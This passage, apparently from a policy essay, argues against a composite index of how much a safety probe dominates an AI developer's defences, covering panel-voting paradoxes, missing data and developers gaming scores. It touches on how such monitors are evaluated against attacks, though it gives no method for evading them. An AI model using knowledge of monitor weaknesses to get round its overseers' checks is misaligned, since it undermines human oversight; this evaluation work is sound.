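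An **expert panel** can consider evidence that doesn't fit into a formula. It can also conclude that nobody knows, which is probably the right answer on protection. But its verdict can depend on what it votes on. Suppose three experts agree that the probe dominates if and only if it controls most decisions and protection would fall noticeably without it. One expert accepts both claims, another accepts only the claim about control, and the third accepts only the claim about protection. If they vote on each claim separately, both pass two to one, so the panel concludes that the probe dominates. If they vote directly on dominance, the panel rejects it two to one, because only the first expert accepts both claims.

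Political theorists call this the discursive dilemma, and it could easily arise here. Experts could disagree about control because the probe settles 94.5 percent of exchanges but never refuses one on its own. They could also disagree about protection because nobody has published the relevant test. A panel can avoid the problem by choosing its voting procedure in advance, but that choice may determine the verdict.

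### The case for no composite

People remember a single composite score, and companies respond to public scoring, as they did when they received provisional results from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Every item in that index is a yes-or-no question about disclosure, so the total combines items of the same kind. Readers can also check the evidence behind a score. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a zero on disclosure of how it acquires data, and includes the system card passage that the scorers considered, so readers can dispute the zero. An index of dominance would have to add shares of computation to shares of pages and to rules about launches. Including the evidence for each score would help, but the total still wouldn't measure anything in particular because its parts are so different.

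Missing data make this worse. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the summary has enough information to score only two of the five metrics, disclosed techniques and card space. If each missing score could be anything from 0 to 100, the equally weighted index could range from 4 to 67. Counting missing scores as zero would penalise OpenAI for keeping details from attackers, while leaving them out would base the index entirely on the two metrics that are easiest to game.

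A composite also lets a developer work on whichever component is easiest to raise. On the low reading, Anthropic would gain 20 points by making the probe mandatory on its launch checklist, but might gain none by retraining the probe to catch twice as many attacks.

It is better to publish the scores separately, with a definition and a date for each, and to leave missing scores blank. A finance team can then use the compute share without accepting a view about release policy, and a regulator can ask for the missing figures. For a developer deciding whether to keep a probe, the most useful addition would be the change in attack success when a specified text classifier replaces the probe on the same traffic, at the same false-alarm rate. Embedded evaluators could measure this if their agreements allowed them to reconfigure a test copy of the stack and publish the result.
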